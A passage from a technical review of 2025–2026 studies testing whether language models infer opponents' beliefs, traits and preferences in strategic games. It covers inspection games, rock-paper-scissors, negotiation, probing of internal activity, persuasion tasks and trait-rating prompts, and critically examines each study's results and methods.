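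The comparisons also differ. Xie and colleagues mainly compare forecasts with and without help, and every observer should do better with help. A perfect observer in the attack game was right 70% of the time with the trait and 63% without it. Only the belief reports test attribution, and they concern a passing belief rather than a lasting disposition. The same model could easily name a wargame player's trait more accurately than it predicts the player's moves, and also forecast a hider's moves better when given the hider's belief.

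The hide-and-seek experiment, unlike the wargame benchmark, tests Yin and colleagues' suggestion that models fail to use what they infer. GPT-5.4 chose well when given the true belief and much less well when it relied on its own, so the problem lay in the inference. In a separate check, it chose the action that fitted its own forecast in all 54 decisions. This evidence comes from a handful of short matches, but it indicates that GPT-5.4 acted consistently on its inferences, which were often poor.

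### People and models against the same opponents

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two games. The people believed they were playing against other people, but all the opponents were programs.

One game was the Inspection Game, in which the participant now played the employee, who earned 50 points for working when the employer inspected or shirking when it didn't, and nothing otherwise. Over 150 rounds, the program playing the employer tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices affected the employee's expectations. In some runs, Sohail and colleagues used social chain-of-thought, prompting the model to predict the opponent's choice before making its own. They did not use it with GPT-5, which already reasons before answering.

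| Player | Points per round, ordinary prompt | Points per round, social chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.2 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from people. This is a low standard, because people anticipated the employer only slightly more often than chance. An employee who tossed a coin would earn 25 points per round whatever the employer did. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini all scored far below that. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in only 4.8%, and the employer learned to inspect them.

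Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains from social chain-of-thought to better predictive reasoning, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices more often than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse. Both models still earned much more with social chain-of-thought than without it, probably because making a prediction each round made their own choices harder for the employer to anticipate. DeepSeek's score of 25.1 points is what a player choosing at random would be expected to earn.

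The other game, rock-paper-scissors, tested whether players adapt to opponents with different depths of reasoning. Its levels start lower than those in hide-and-seek, so level 1 here resembles ToM0 there. A level-0 program tends to repeat its own past choices, a level-1 program predicts the other player's move from the frequency of past moves, and a level-2 program reasons about a level-1 player. Each block lasted 40 rounds. Sohail and colleagues replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the letters J, Q and Z to keep models from relying on habits associated with the words.

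A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek at every opponent level. With each additional opponent level, the average score per round fell by 0.03 points for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5. Social chain-of-thought halved DeepSeek's decline but did not raise its overall score.

The conditions favoured the models. Before each choice, they saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and relied on memory. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer comparison would give both the same record. GPT-5's advantage over people therefore reflects both whatever it understood about the opponent and its better access to the evidence.

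In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), each model played rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each. A player who spotted a program's pattern could beat it. The leading models won more often than people did, and against more complex programs. Models have probably improved quickly, because in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), an agent that used GPT-4o to propose and test hypotheses about its opponent struggled even with a program that copied its previous move.

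However, most of these programs have no beliefs or desires to infer, and a simple table of which move usually follows which can be enough to beat them.

### What a fitted cognitive model can prove

Sohail and colleagues also tried to determine how each player reasoned from nothing but the player's choices. The method starts with several rules that a player might be following. Under fictitious play, for example, the employee keeps an estimate of the chance that the employer won't inspect and updates it after every round:

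new estimate = old estimate + η × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and η (eta) is the learning rate. With η at 0.3, an estimate of 50% rises to 65% after a round without inspection, then falls to about 46% if the employer inspects in the next round. Another formula turns the estimate into a probability of working or shirking.

The researcher can then calculate how probable the player's recorded choices would be under the rule, and find the values of η and the other settings that make them most probable. The researcher can repeat this for every candidate rule to see which one predicts the choices best, after correcting for the fact that more flexible rules fit any data better.

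The candidate rules for the employee in the Inspection Game differ in how far they take the employer into account. Under reinforcement learning, the employee repeats actions that have been rewarded and ignores the employer's choices. Under fictitious play, the employee tracks those choices. Under "influence play", the employee also accounts for their own effect on the employer, who expects more work after seeing the employee work and so is less inclined to inspect. A reference rule assumes a fixed chance of working and no learning.

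Influence play best fitted the behaviour of people and GPT-5. With ordinary prompts, reinforcement learning best fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, while no learning rule beat the reference for Gemini. With social chain-of-thought, fictitious play best fitted DeepSeek, and influence play best fitted GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Sohail and colleagues interpret this change as a shift towards more sophisticated reasoning about the opponent.

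A rule can beat the other candidates and still be wrong, so Sohail and colleagues simulated each winning rule to see whether it would behave like the player. Influence play reproduced people's rate of working, rate of switching and payoff to within 5 percentage points. The reinforcement-learning rule for DeepSeek predicted work in 66% of rounds, but DeepSeek worked in only 1.4%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 4.8%. Influence play reproduced GPT-5's rate of working and payoff but not its rate of switching, which was 43% in the simulation and 53% in the actual game.

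Even a rule that passes this check describes a pattern of choices, not the process that produced them. For example, the fit classed Gemini, when prompted, as a player with beliefs about the employer's beliefs, but Gemini's stated predictions of the employer were less accurate than chance. Different rules can also produce nearly the same choices. In rock-paper-scissors, two rules called ToMk and CHASE predicted GPT-5's choices equally well before the correction for flexibility, and ToMk fitted best after it.

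CHASE estimates, round by round, the level of reasoning a player seems to attribute to the opponent, so Sohail and colleagues used it to judge how well players adapted. GPT-5's choices suggested that it had recognised each opponent's level and was reasoning one step beyond it. People and DeepSeek did this clearly only against the simplest opponent. The beliefs that CHASE estimates are quantities in a rule fitted to players' choices, and no player reported them. The analysis also left out the 45% of rounds in which the rule found no dominant belief. Players whose choices showed more correct adaptation did not score significantly higher in any group, although adapting correctly should help a player win.

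Xie and colleagues could check their model's reports against an opponent's known beliefs. Fitting instead uses a player's own choices to guess how the player reasoned, and for a language model there is no record of that reasoning to check the guess against.

### Recognising a strategy and carrying it out

When an opponent follows a known rule, researchers can also test whether a model recognises the kind of player separately from whether it predicts the next move. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave models records of rock-paper-scissors between two anonymous players and a list of possible strategies. Sixteen strategies chose moves at random with fixed probabilities, such as half rock and half paper. Three reacted to the other player's last move by copying it, playing what would have beaten it, or playing what would have lost to it.

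The models first had to identify both players. A statistical program that calculated how probable the record was under each strategy identified every player correctly, so the records contained all the information needed. The models often failed, and they did worse with longer records. GPT-4.1 identified 70% of the reacting players after 100 rounds but only 42% after 1,000. All seven models did worse on average with reacting players than with random ones, although the difference was not significant for GPT-5.

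Wang and colleagues then gave four models the true history and asked them to predict the next move. The reacting players always follow their rules, so anyone who knows the rule should predict every move correctly. Random guessing among the three moves would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Named both players correctly | Next move correct, all cases | Next move correct when the model had named the player correctly |
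|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 78% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning | 18% | 52.5% | 66.7% |

The last column resembles the failure that Qiu and colleagues found in GPT-4, which could write a grammar but not apply it. When GPT-5-mini had correctly recognised a player's strategy, such as copying the last move, it still predicted the next move wrongly in 30% of cases. The two stronger models rarely made this mistake. They were worse at recognising strategies than at predicting moves, although naming both players' strategies from a list of 19 is a stricter test than choosing one of three moves.

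A model can also predict correctly after naming the wrong player, because many strategies resemble one another. For 282 strategies that the models misidentified, 42% of the continuations they wrote had almost exactly the right proportions of rock, paper and scissors. A tester who compared only these proportions would have concluded that the models understood the player in those cases.

With more complicated rules, the difficulty shifted from recognising a rule to following it. Some players looked at both sides' moves in the last two rounds and played whichever move was missing. DeepSeek with reasoning still recognised these players well, but it followed their rules much less reliably when it continued the game for 1,000 rounds. A follow-up replaced the players with sequences of letters, in which the next letter depended on up to eight earlier ones. Models continued the longest-range sequences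 poorly even when the prompt included every transition probability.

Models therefore can't always easily use the information they are given. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 needed only one step to get from a hider's belief to its likely action, while in the eight-letter task these models had to keep consulting a long rule as the sequence grew. A wargame is probably closer to the eight-letter task, because the observer must work out what a trait implies for a whole map.

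### Inferring preferences from offers

Most of the programs described so far have beliefs or rules but nothing much like a trait. Negotiating programs come closer, because each has lasting preferences that shape all its offers. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight language models could infer such preferences.

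The negotiators exchanged offers on several issues at once, such as the destination and accommodation for a holiday. Each had a weight for every issue and a value for every option, and the worth of an offer was

U(offer) = sum over issues of (weight of the issue × value of the option offered).

If a negotiator gives the destination a weight of 0.7 and the accommodation 0.3, and values Paris at 1 and a hostel at 0.5, an offer of a hostel in Paris is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The language models saw one side's offers and the time left at each offer, and had to infer all of that side's weights and values. Four programs negotiated with one another in five settings, for 60 sessions of at most 20 rounds. Each session provided two inference tasks, one for each side.

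Kuru and colleagues compared the models with two simple methods, Frequentist and Scientist. Frequentist increases an issue's weight whenever the negotiator keeps the same option in two successive offers, and values an option by how often it appears. Scientist compares blocks of offers instead of single ones. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of all possible deals correlated with the negotiator's true ranking. The last column is the unweighted mean of the five settings.

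| Method | Car | Fruit | Energy | Holiday | Island | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Scientist | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
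| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

In Kuru and colleagues' table, the best of the eight language models beat both simple methods, Scientist and Frequentist, in two settings, tied with Scientist in two and lost to both in the Island setting, where the two sides' interests conflicted most. Averaged over the settings, none of the eight ranked deals as well as Frequentist, which only counts repetitions. Kuru and colleagues describe the results more favourably, writing that the models generally outperformed the simple methods in most settings.

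Some models did better at estimating how much each deal was worth, as opposed to which deal was better. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.20 for Scientist and 0.24 for Frequentist. DeepSeek R1 had the largest error, 0.29, and the lowest correlation. It had been the best of the three models at inferring traits in the wargame, but that skill did not carry over to this game.

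The prompt also told the models that early offers reflect a negotiator's true ideals, that later ones show concessions, and that issues on which the offers rarely change matter more. The simple methods make much the same assumptions, and the programmed negotiators tended to concede over time as the prompt described. The models therefore had to apply a rule they had been given, which is easier than working out how a negotiator's priorities affect its offers. Kuru and colleagues did not ask the models to predict the next offer, and a model that recovered a negotiator's priorities might still have been unable to predict it.

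## What models represent and what they do with it

When a language model misjudges an opponent, it may have failed to work out what the opponent is like, or its internal activity may contain the right information without the answer reflecting it. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened. Rephrasing the question could help only if the information is there. Sohail and colleagues had only players' choices to work from. With open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, researchers can also look for the information inside the model.

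### Reading a fact from a model's activity

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, often several thousand for each word or part of a word, and recalculates them at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact, such as the opponent's type, from such a list. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

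where h₁ to hₙ are the model's numbers, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant.

For the attack game, a researcher could give a model the records of several thousand players of known type and save the numbers it computes just before choosing its own move. Without changing the model, the researcher could then train a probe, a separate set of weights applied to those numbers, to give risk-seekers high scores and risk-averse players low ones. If the probe also sorts new players correctly, the model's activity contains information about their risk preference.

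Finding information with a probe does not prove that the model uses it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe may detect something that accompanies the fact rather than the fact itself, and later layers may not use what the probe finds. In the attack game, for example, a probe might only detect how often the word "attack" appears. A powerful probe could even learn to compute the answer itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two checks. Researchers can compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task, or remove the information from the model's activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

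In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used removal to test a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and broke its activity into 16,384 components. Of the 100 components that mattered most to the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 components that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The contrast was smaller, at 12% and 8.5%, on statements that had not been used to choose the components.

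A model may use information that a probe fails to detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined models that count objects in images. Altering the activity in some middle layers changed the models' counts, although probes could read little about the count there.

### Hidden facts in three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) as they played three games with hidden information. In a repeated game with two actions, A and B, the opponent chose between them with fixed probabilities. In a simple form of poker, each of three players held one private card numbered from 1 to 20. In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide that they don't know it. Everyone gives a one-word clue, then votes on who the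 chameleon is.

Sobotka and colleagues tried to read five hidden facts from the models' activity just before each model chose an action, and also asked the models about each fact in words. Probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the facts: the opponent's probability of each action, the opponent's card, the identity of the chameleon, and the equilibrium of the repeated game (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own). The models' answers were more accurate only for the secret word, for which Sobotka and colleagues didn't train a probe but compared the model's activity with its representations of the 16 possible words.

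The probes have an advantage in this comparison. For the repeated games, they were trained on 2,600 labelled examples, while the models had no such training and had to answer without chain-of-thought. If a model regularly outputs 90% when the correct figure is 70%, a trained probe can learn to correct the error. It would be fairer to train a second small classifier on the models' stated answers.

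A probe might also do the inference itself, using traces of the game record in the model's activity. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of the repeated games and compared it with the probe of Llama 3.1. The predictor estimated the opponent's action probabilities almost as well as the probe did, because counting past actions is enough to estimate them. For the equilibrium, the predictor did no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better.

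The same was true of the opponent's type, which Sobotka and colleagues studied separately. In one example, the prompt stated that the opponent was one of two types, the first playing A 28% of the time and the second 63%. The simple predictor must weight each past A the same way in every game, but an A is evidence for the second type in this game and may be evidence for the first in another. Llama must therefore have combined the record of past moves with the stated percentages before the probe read its activity. A stricter check would be to run the probe on a network with random weights, which also mixes its inputs in complicated ways but has learned nothing.

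This check covers only two of the probes' four wins, and it supports the claim that the model did the inference for only one of those two, the equilibrium. It also supports that claim for the opponent's type, which is not among the four wins but is the closest of these facts to a trait.

### Longer inferences and later rounds

Estimates of the opponent's type became less accurate as the inference required more steps. When the model only had to match the opponent's past actions to one of two stated strategies, probes of the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to derive the strategies first. Some probes then did little better than chance. A more powerful probe showed the same decline.

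Some of these tasks would be harder even for a perfect observer. With the 28% and 63% types, such an observer would be right about 92% of the time after 15 rounds. In Sobotka and colleagues' example of the hardest version, the payoffs imply that the types play A about 51% and 70% of the time, and the same observer would be right only 78% of the time.

The open models' drop in the red-and-blue version is harder to attribute to the task's difficulty. In the printed example, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%, so a few red rounds are almost enough to identify the type. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning, did better with two colours than with one strategy per type. The open models' drop therefore looks like a real weakness in combining steps.

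Sobotka and colleagues also compared the models' belief updates with Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks the 28% and 63% types are equally likely and then sees an A. The odds of the 63% type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, which takes its probability from 50% to 69%. An observer who moves only to 60% has multiplied the odds by 1.5, which is half the correct change on a logarithmic scale.

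Across many repeated games, the correlation between the changes in the internal estimates and the correct changes fell by more than half by round 10. In poker and The Chameleon, this happened by the third turn. Llama's early changes in the repeated games were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The stated estimates followed Bayes' rule less closely than the internal ones at the start, and they also drifted away from it. The measure concerns changes from one round to the next, so an estimate can still become more accurate over a game while its updates get worse.

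### From an estimate to an action

Sobotka and colleagues calculated what a player would earn by always choosing the best response to the model's internal estimates. This strategy would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 repeated games. Llama's own play covered only 34% of the distance from random choice to perfect play, which is equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time, with games weighted by their stakes.

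The 95% figure exaggerates how badly the models played, because the comparison used the probability a model gave to each action. A model that chose the better action with 99% probability would still count as one that could have earned more. The 34% figure is more informative, and it still indicates a large loss.

Some of this loss is unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. In their printed example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a player can see that B is better without estimating what the opponent will do. Llama also favoured the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better, and it still favoured A when the order of the actions changed. Separate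 results for games in which the better action depends on the opponent would show how much of the loss comes from failing to use estimates of the opponent.

Sobotka and colleagues also tried to change the estimates directly by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activity. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards those they would make against a different opponent in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it worked no better than chance. The models may make little use of their estimates, or the probe may read components that don't drive the choice, as Tiwari and colleagues' experiment suggests. Sobotka and colleagues reply that in either case the model had accurate information available and did not use it. That fairly describes the loss, but it leaves open whether the models held anything like a belief that they then ignored.

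Adding the estimates to the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably raise their payoffs. By contrast, in the hide-and-seek experiment in *Beyond Successful Play*, the stronger GPT-5.4 used the opponent's true beliefs well.

Outside researchers can't inspect the internal activity of the leading commercial models, so Sobotka and colleagues tested only what these models stated. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much more accurate than models that answered at once. They also drifted from Bayes' rule more slowly and showed little of the preference for one letter. GPT-5.4 mini, which did not write out its reasoning, would have gained from following its own stated estimates in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Newer models evidently make better use of what they can state about an opponent, at least in very simple games. It is unknown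 whether their internal estimates are also better than the ones they state.

### Predicting an opponent and adapting to it

A model can state a correct prediction and still use it poorly. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call the ability to predict others' behaviour "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to it "functional theory of mind". They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Models gained one point for each win and lost one for each loss.

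The table compares the models with a simple program that learns from a record of past results. Losses are in points per round, relative to perfect play.

| Player | Correct predictions | Loss if it had acted on its predictions | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

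Llama-2 predicted "rock" almost every time, yet it kept playing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This mixture is the equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can exploit it. But always playing paper would win every round against an opponent who always plays rock, and the mixture wins only a third of them.

The prediction is weak evidence that the model represents a player, because a language model that has just read "rock" dozens of times will tend to continue with "rock" anyway. Llama-3 70B also failed to adapt when Riemer and colleagues told it what the opponent was about to play, losing 0.24 points per round. Stressing in the prompt that it should maximise its reward reduced the loss to 0.15. When they then removed the history of play, the loss rose to 1.28, worse than random choice, although the prompt still contained the opponent's move and the payoffs. With the history but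 without the payoffs, the loss was only 0.10. The model seems to have relied on what had worked before, and to have had trouble finding the winning move from the payoffs.

The Qwen model in the last row did the reverse, playing almost perfectly while predicting poorly, which Riemer and colleagues call puzzling. One possible explanation is that a player can find a winning move by trial and error and repeat it without predicting anything. Functional theory of mind, as they define it, therefore need not involve representing another mind. Their table-based program doesn't represent other minds, and it lost less than most of the language models.

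Predicting the next move accurately may not be enough to play well when the opponent reacts to the player's moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against such an opponent, the same Qwen model predicted 89% of the opponent's moves correctly but lost 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the table-based program. Defecting always scores more in the current round, but it can lead the opponent to defect in return, so a player has to consider how its choice will affect later rounds.

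### Asking before persuading

In these games, players get evidence about the opponent without having to look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested players who had to seek it out. They use "planning theory of mind" to mean the ability to plan changes in someone's mental states and, through them, in their behaviour.

The player has to persuade a program to choose a particular one of three proposals, for instance on AI policy. The proposals differ in their effects on things such as development speed and public trust. The program has fixed preferences about these effects but lacks four of the facts, and it picks the proposal with the highest value given the facts it has. Telling it two particular facts makes it choose the player's proposal, but telling it all four makes it choose a different one. In the "revealed" condition,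 the player can see the program's preferences and which facts it has. In the "hidden" condition, the player has to ask, and the program answers truthfully but volunteers nothing.

People succeeded in 29% of games when the program's states were hidden, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview. When the states were revealed, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. The later model o3 showed the same pattern in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, succeeding in 6% of games when the states were hidden and 65% when they were revealed. Disclosing facts at random would succeed about 7.5% of the time.

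Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds and language models lack one, but the models' main failure was not asking the program what it knew and wanted. People asked about all of this in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. In 20 further games with hidden states, Moore and colleagues made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking and disclosing. It then succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as when it could see the answers from the start. It could evidently use information about the program's preferences, but seldom asked for it without being made to choose.

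People scored only 22% in the revealed condition, which also suggests that the task tests much besides social understanding. A persuader must track up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants did not fully understand the instructions.

The models' weakness mattered less when the other player was human. In a later experiment, people took the program's place and followed preferences the researchers assigned them. When those preferences were hidden from the persuader, o3 persuaded 51% of them and human persuaders 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 asked about the other player's knowledge or wishes less than once every two games. Unlike the program, people could say what they wanted without being asked, and some may have gone along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it. Success at changing people's choices is therefore weak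 evidence that a model has inferred what they think.

### Two separate gaps

The gap in the wargame benchmark is between inferring an opponent's trait and predicting the opponent's next action. Sobotka and colleagues and Riemer and colleagues studied a later step, from what a player can tell about an opponent to what the player then does. Their results can't explain the wargame scores, because the benchmark's prediction questions never asked for the model's own move. Sobotka and colleagues' repeated games also don't show whether attribution is easier than prediction, because the opponent's probabilities never change, so an estimate of them is both a description of the opponent and a forecast of its next action. Like the wargame gap, the inconsistency that Muchovej and colleagues found in GPT-4o concerns only what the model inferred and predicted about others.

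A player can have a perfect forecast and still choose badly. Suppose a player knows that an opponent attacks in 70% of rounds and holds in the rest. Digging in earns 3 points against an attack and nothing against a hold, while advancing earns 1 point against an attack and 6 against a hold. Digging in therefore earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points per round, and advancing earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5. A player who prepares for the most likely move digs in and earns 0.4 fewer points per round on average.

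Yin and colleagues' claim that models fail to use their inferences in later planning could mean that a model doesn't use the trait to predict the opponent, or that it doesn't use the prediction to choose its own move. A tester could ask the model for the opponent's trait, the probability of each possible next action by the opponent, and the model's own move in the same position, then score that move against both the opponent's true probabilities and the model's forecast. A move that is best under the forecast but not under the true probabilities suggests a bad forecast, while a move that is poor even under the forecast suggests a failure in choosing the move.

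## Attempts to improve the two abilities

Researchers can also find where a model fails by adding a step to the task and seeing what improves. If a model chooses better after writing down its opponent's traits, it was probably failing to infer them or to use the inference. But an added step often changes something else, such as giving the model a second look at the record, which could also explain the improvement. A higher payoff is also weak evidence of better understanding, since *Beyond Successful Play* showed in hide-and-seek matches that a model can earn more without understanding its opponent better.

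### Rating the partner first

In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) have models rate their partners during a game. After each round, the model reviews the history, scores its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, and briefly notes the evidence for each score. Four traits concern competence (ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency) and four concern warmth (goal alignment, collaboration, trustworthiness and maliciousness). The method involves no training and instead adds the ratings to the prompt for the model's next decision.

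In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt with a scripted partner. Each partner had fixed probabilities of choosing the cooperative action and of carrying out the action it chose. Each probability was 0 or 1 for consistent partners and 0.15 or 0.85 for noisy ones. For comparison, the same model also played with the same history and chain-of-thought but no ratings. In every round, the researchers asked the model whether its partner was cooperative and competent, and compared the model's move with the best move against that partner.

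They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of "cooperative" answers that are right) and recall (the share of cooperative partners that the model recognises):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If half the partners are cooperative, guessing by coin toss gives an F1 score of 0.50. Labelling every partner cooperative gives 0.67, because precision is 50% and recall is 100%.

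| F1 without ratings / with ratings | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all partners | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.81 |
| Competence, all partners | 0.69 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Cooperation, noisy partners | 0.02 / 0.49 | 0.34 / 0.80 |
| Competence, noisy partners | 0.06 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Best action | 0.71 / 0.82 | 0.20 / 0.75 |

Attribution improved in both games, although 0.73 is only slightly better than labelling every partner cooperative. The score of 0.02 is so far below chance that the model must have answered "no" about nearly every cooperative partner. This looks more like a strong bias towards one answer, as with "long-term" in the wargame, than an inability to tell partners apart.

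### Whether the trait made the difference

The model's decisions improved along with its attribution of traits. In the prisoner's dilemma, its better judgements of competence may explain the better decisions. Its judgements of cooperation also improved, but they can't be the reason, because the best move in this version of the game depends only on the partner's competence. Whatever the partner chooses, a player does better by testifying if the partner carries out that choice and by staying silent if the partner fails to.

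In the stag hunt, choosing stag earns 5 points if the partner also chooses stag and succeeds, and nothing otherwise, while choosing hare always earns 2. Stag is therefore worthwhile only with a partner who is both cooperative and competent. On average, the model's payoff fell 65% short of the best possible without ratings and 15% short with them. However, if the four kinds of consistent partner are equally common, a player who always chooses hare also falls 15% short on average, and one who always chooses stag falls 75% short. With the ratings, the model may have learned whom to trust, or it may have become more cautious in general. Separate results for partners who are both cooperative and competent would show which.

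Ratings also require an extra pass through the history, which could itself improve decisions. The best test of this is an experiment with frozen ratings. The model played 25 rounds, rated its partner, and then began a new game against a partner with the same traits. It kept the ratings, which it could not update, but lost the record of the earlier game. Cooperation F1 was 0.78 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.70 in the stag hunt, far above the scores without ratings. Decisions were about as good as with continuous updates, and better in the early rounds. The model therefore didn't need to keep rereading the history to benefit from the ratings.

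This doesn't prove that the model needed traits, because the frozen ratings summarised 25 rounds that the comparison model had never seen. A plain count such as "cooperated in 24 of 25 rounds" might have helped just as much. The question of whether the partner was cooperative was also easy, because the prompt already contained a rating for collaboration.

A count of past moves is less useful when the game changes, because how often a partner hunted stag doesn't directly show whether they will stay silent. Abdurahman and colleagues tested whether ratings from one game helped in the other. Ratings from the stag hunt worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, with an F1 of 0.70 for cooperation and 0.97 for competence. Ratings from the prisoner's dilemma worked less well in the stag hunt, where F1 was only 0.59 for cooperation. For competence it was 0.79, below the 0.85 that the model achieved without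 ratings. The gain therefore partly transfers to new games with a familiar kind of partner. Old ratings could also reduce accuracy when a partner's traits suddenly changed halfway through a game. In the stag hunt, the model then scored 0.59 for competence with ratings and 0.71 without them.

The content of the ratings matters as well. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies, villagers played by GPT-4o-mini won 26% of games without ratings, 32% with their own and 44% with ratings written by Qwen3-8B. All the ratings took the same form, so form alone can't explain the difference. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everyone mildly positively, which gave players little to act on. On a research task, however, Qwen3-8B agents gained more from GPT-4o-mini's ratings than from their own.

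Abdurahman and colleagues also report that the ratings predict agents' actions. In Werewolf, players whom others had rated as malicious were more likely to be voted out, and those rated as trustworthy were less likely. The ratings predict how others vote on the rated player, not what that player does next, so this doesn't test action prediction as the wargame did. It also doesn't prove that the ratings caused the votes, because a player who already suspects someone will both rate them badly and vote against them.

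Stronger models may gain little from ratings. With OpenAI's o3, villagers won 99% of games without ratings and 97% with them. None of the experiments included people. The method couldn't have raised the wargame's prediction scores, because those questions already stated the opponent's trait.

### Building a model of the opponent before predicting

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the wargame benchmark, deals with prediction more directly. It separates building a description of the opponent from predicting with it. The description is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from what the opponent can observe, through possible intermediate steps, to what the opponent does.

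After each of the opponent's moves, a language model writes an explanation of why the opponent made it. In a second request, the model turns the explanation into a chain, such as "my last move → opponent's adjustment → opponent's next move", and adds it to a graph. Only steps that keep recurring stay in the graph. To predict the next move, the model works through the graph one step at a time, consulting examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions.

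GPT-4o used this method in three games. One is a number game like the beauty contest, but with 80% of the average as the target. In another, players bid for water to stay alive. The third is a word game in which some players have a different secret word from the rest. The opponents were also GPT-4o, prompted to reason in various ways. In the number game, Cao and colleagues' method won 53% of the time on average, compared with 45% for the next best method, which has the model reason about what others think it will do. In the auction, GPT-4o survived for 7.8 rounds on average with Cao and colleagues' method, compared with 7.1. The method also won most often in the word game.

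Cao and colleagues then added the parts of the method one at a time in the number game. The error is how far the forecasts were from the opponent's choices.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed graph from observations straight to actions | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps learned from play | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely repeated steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
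| With examples of successful reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

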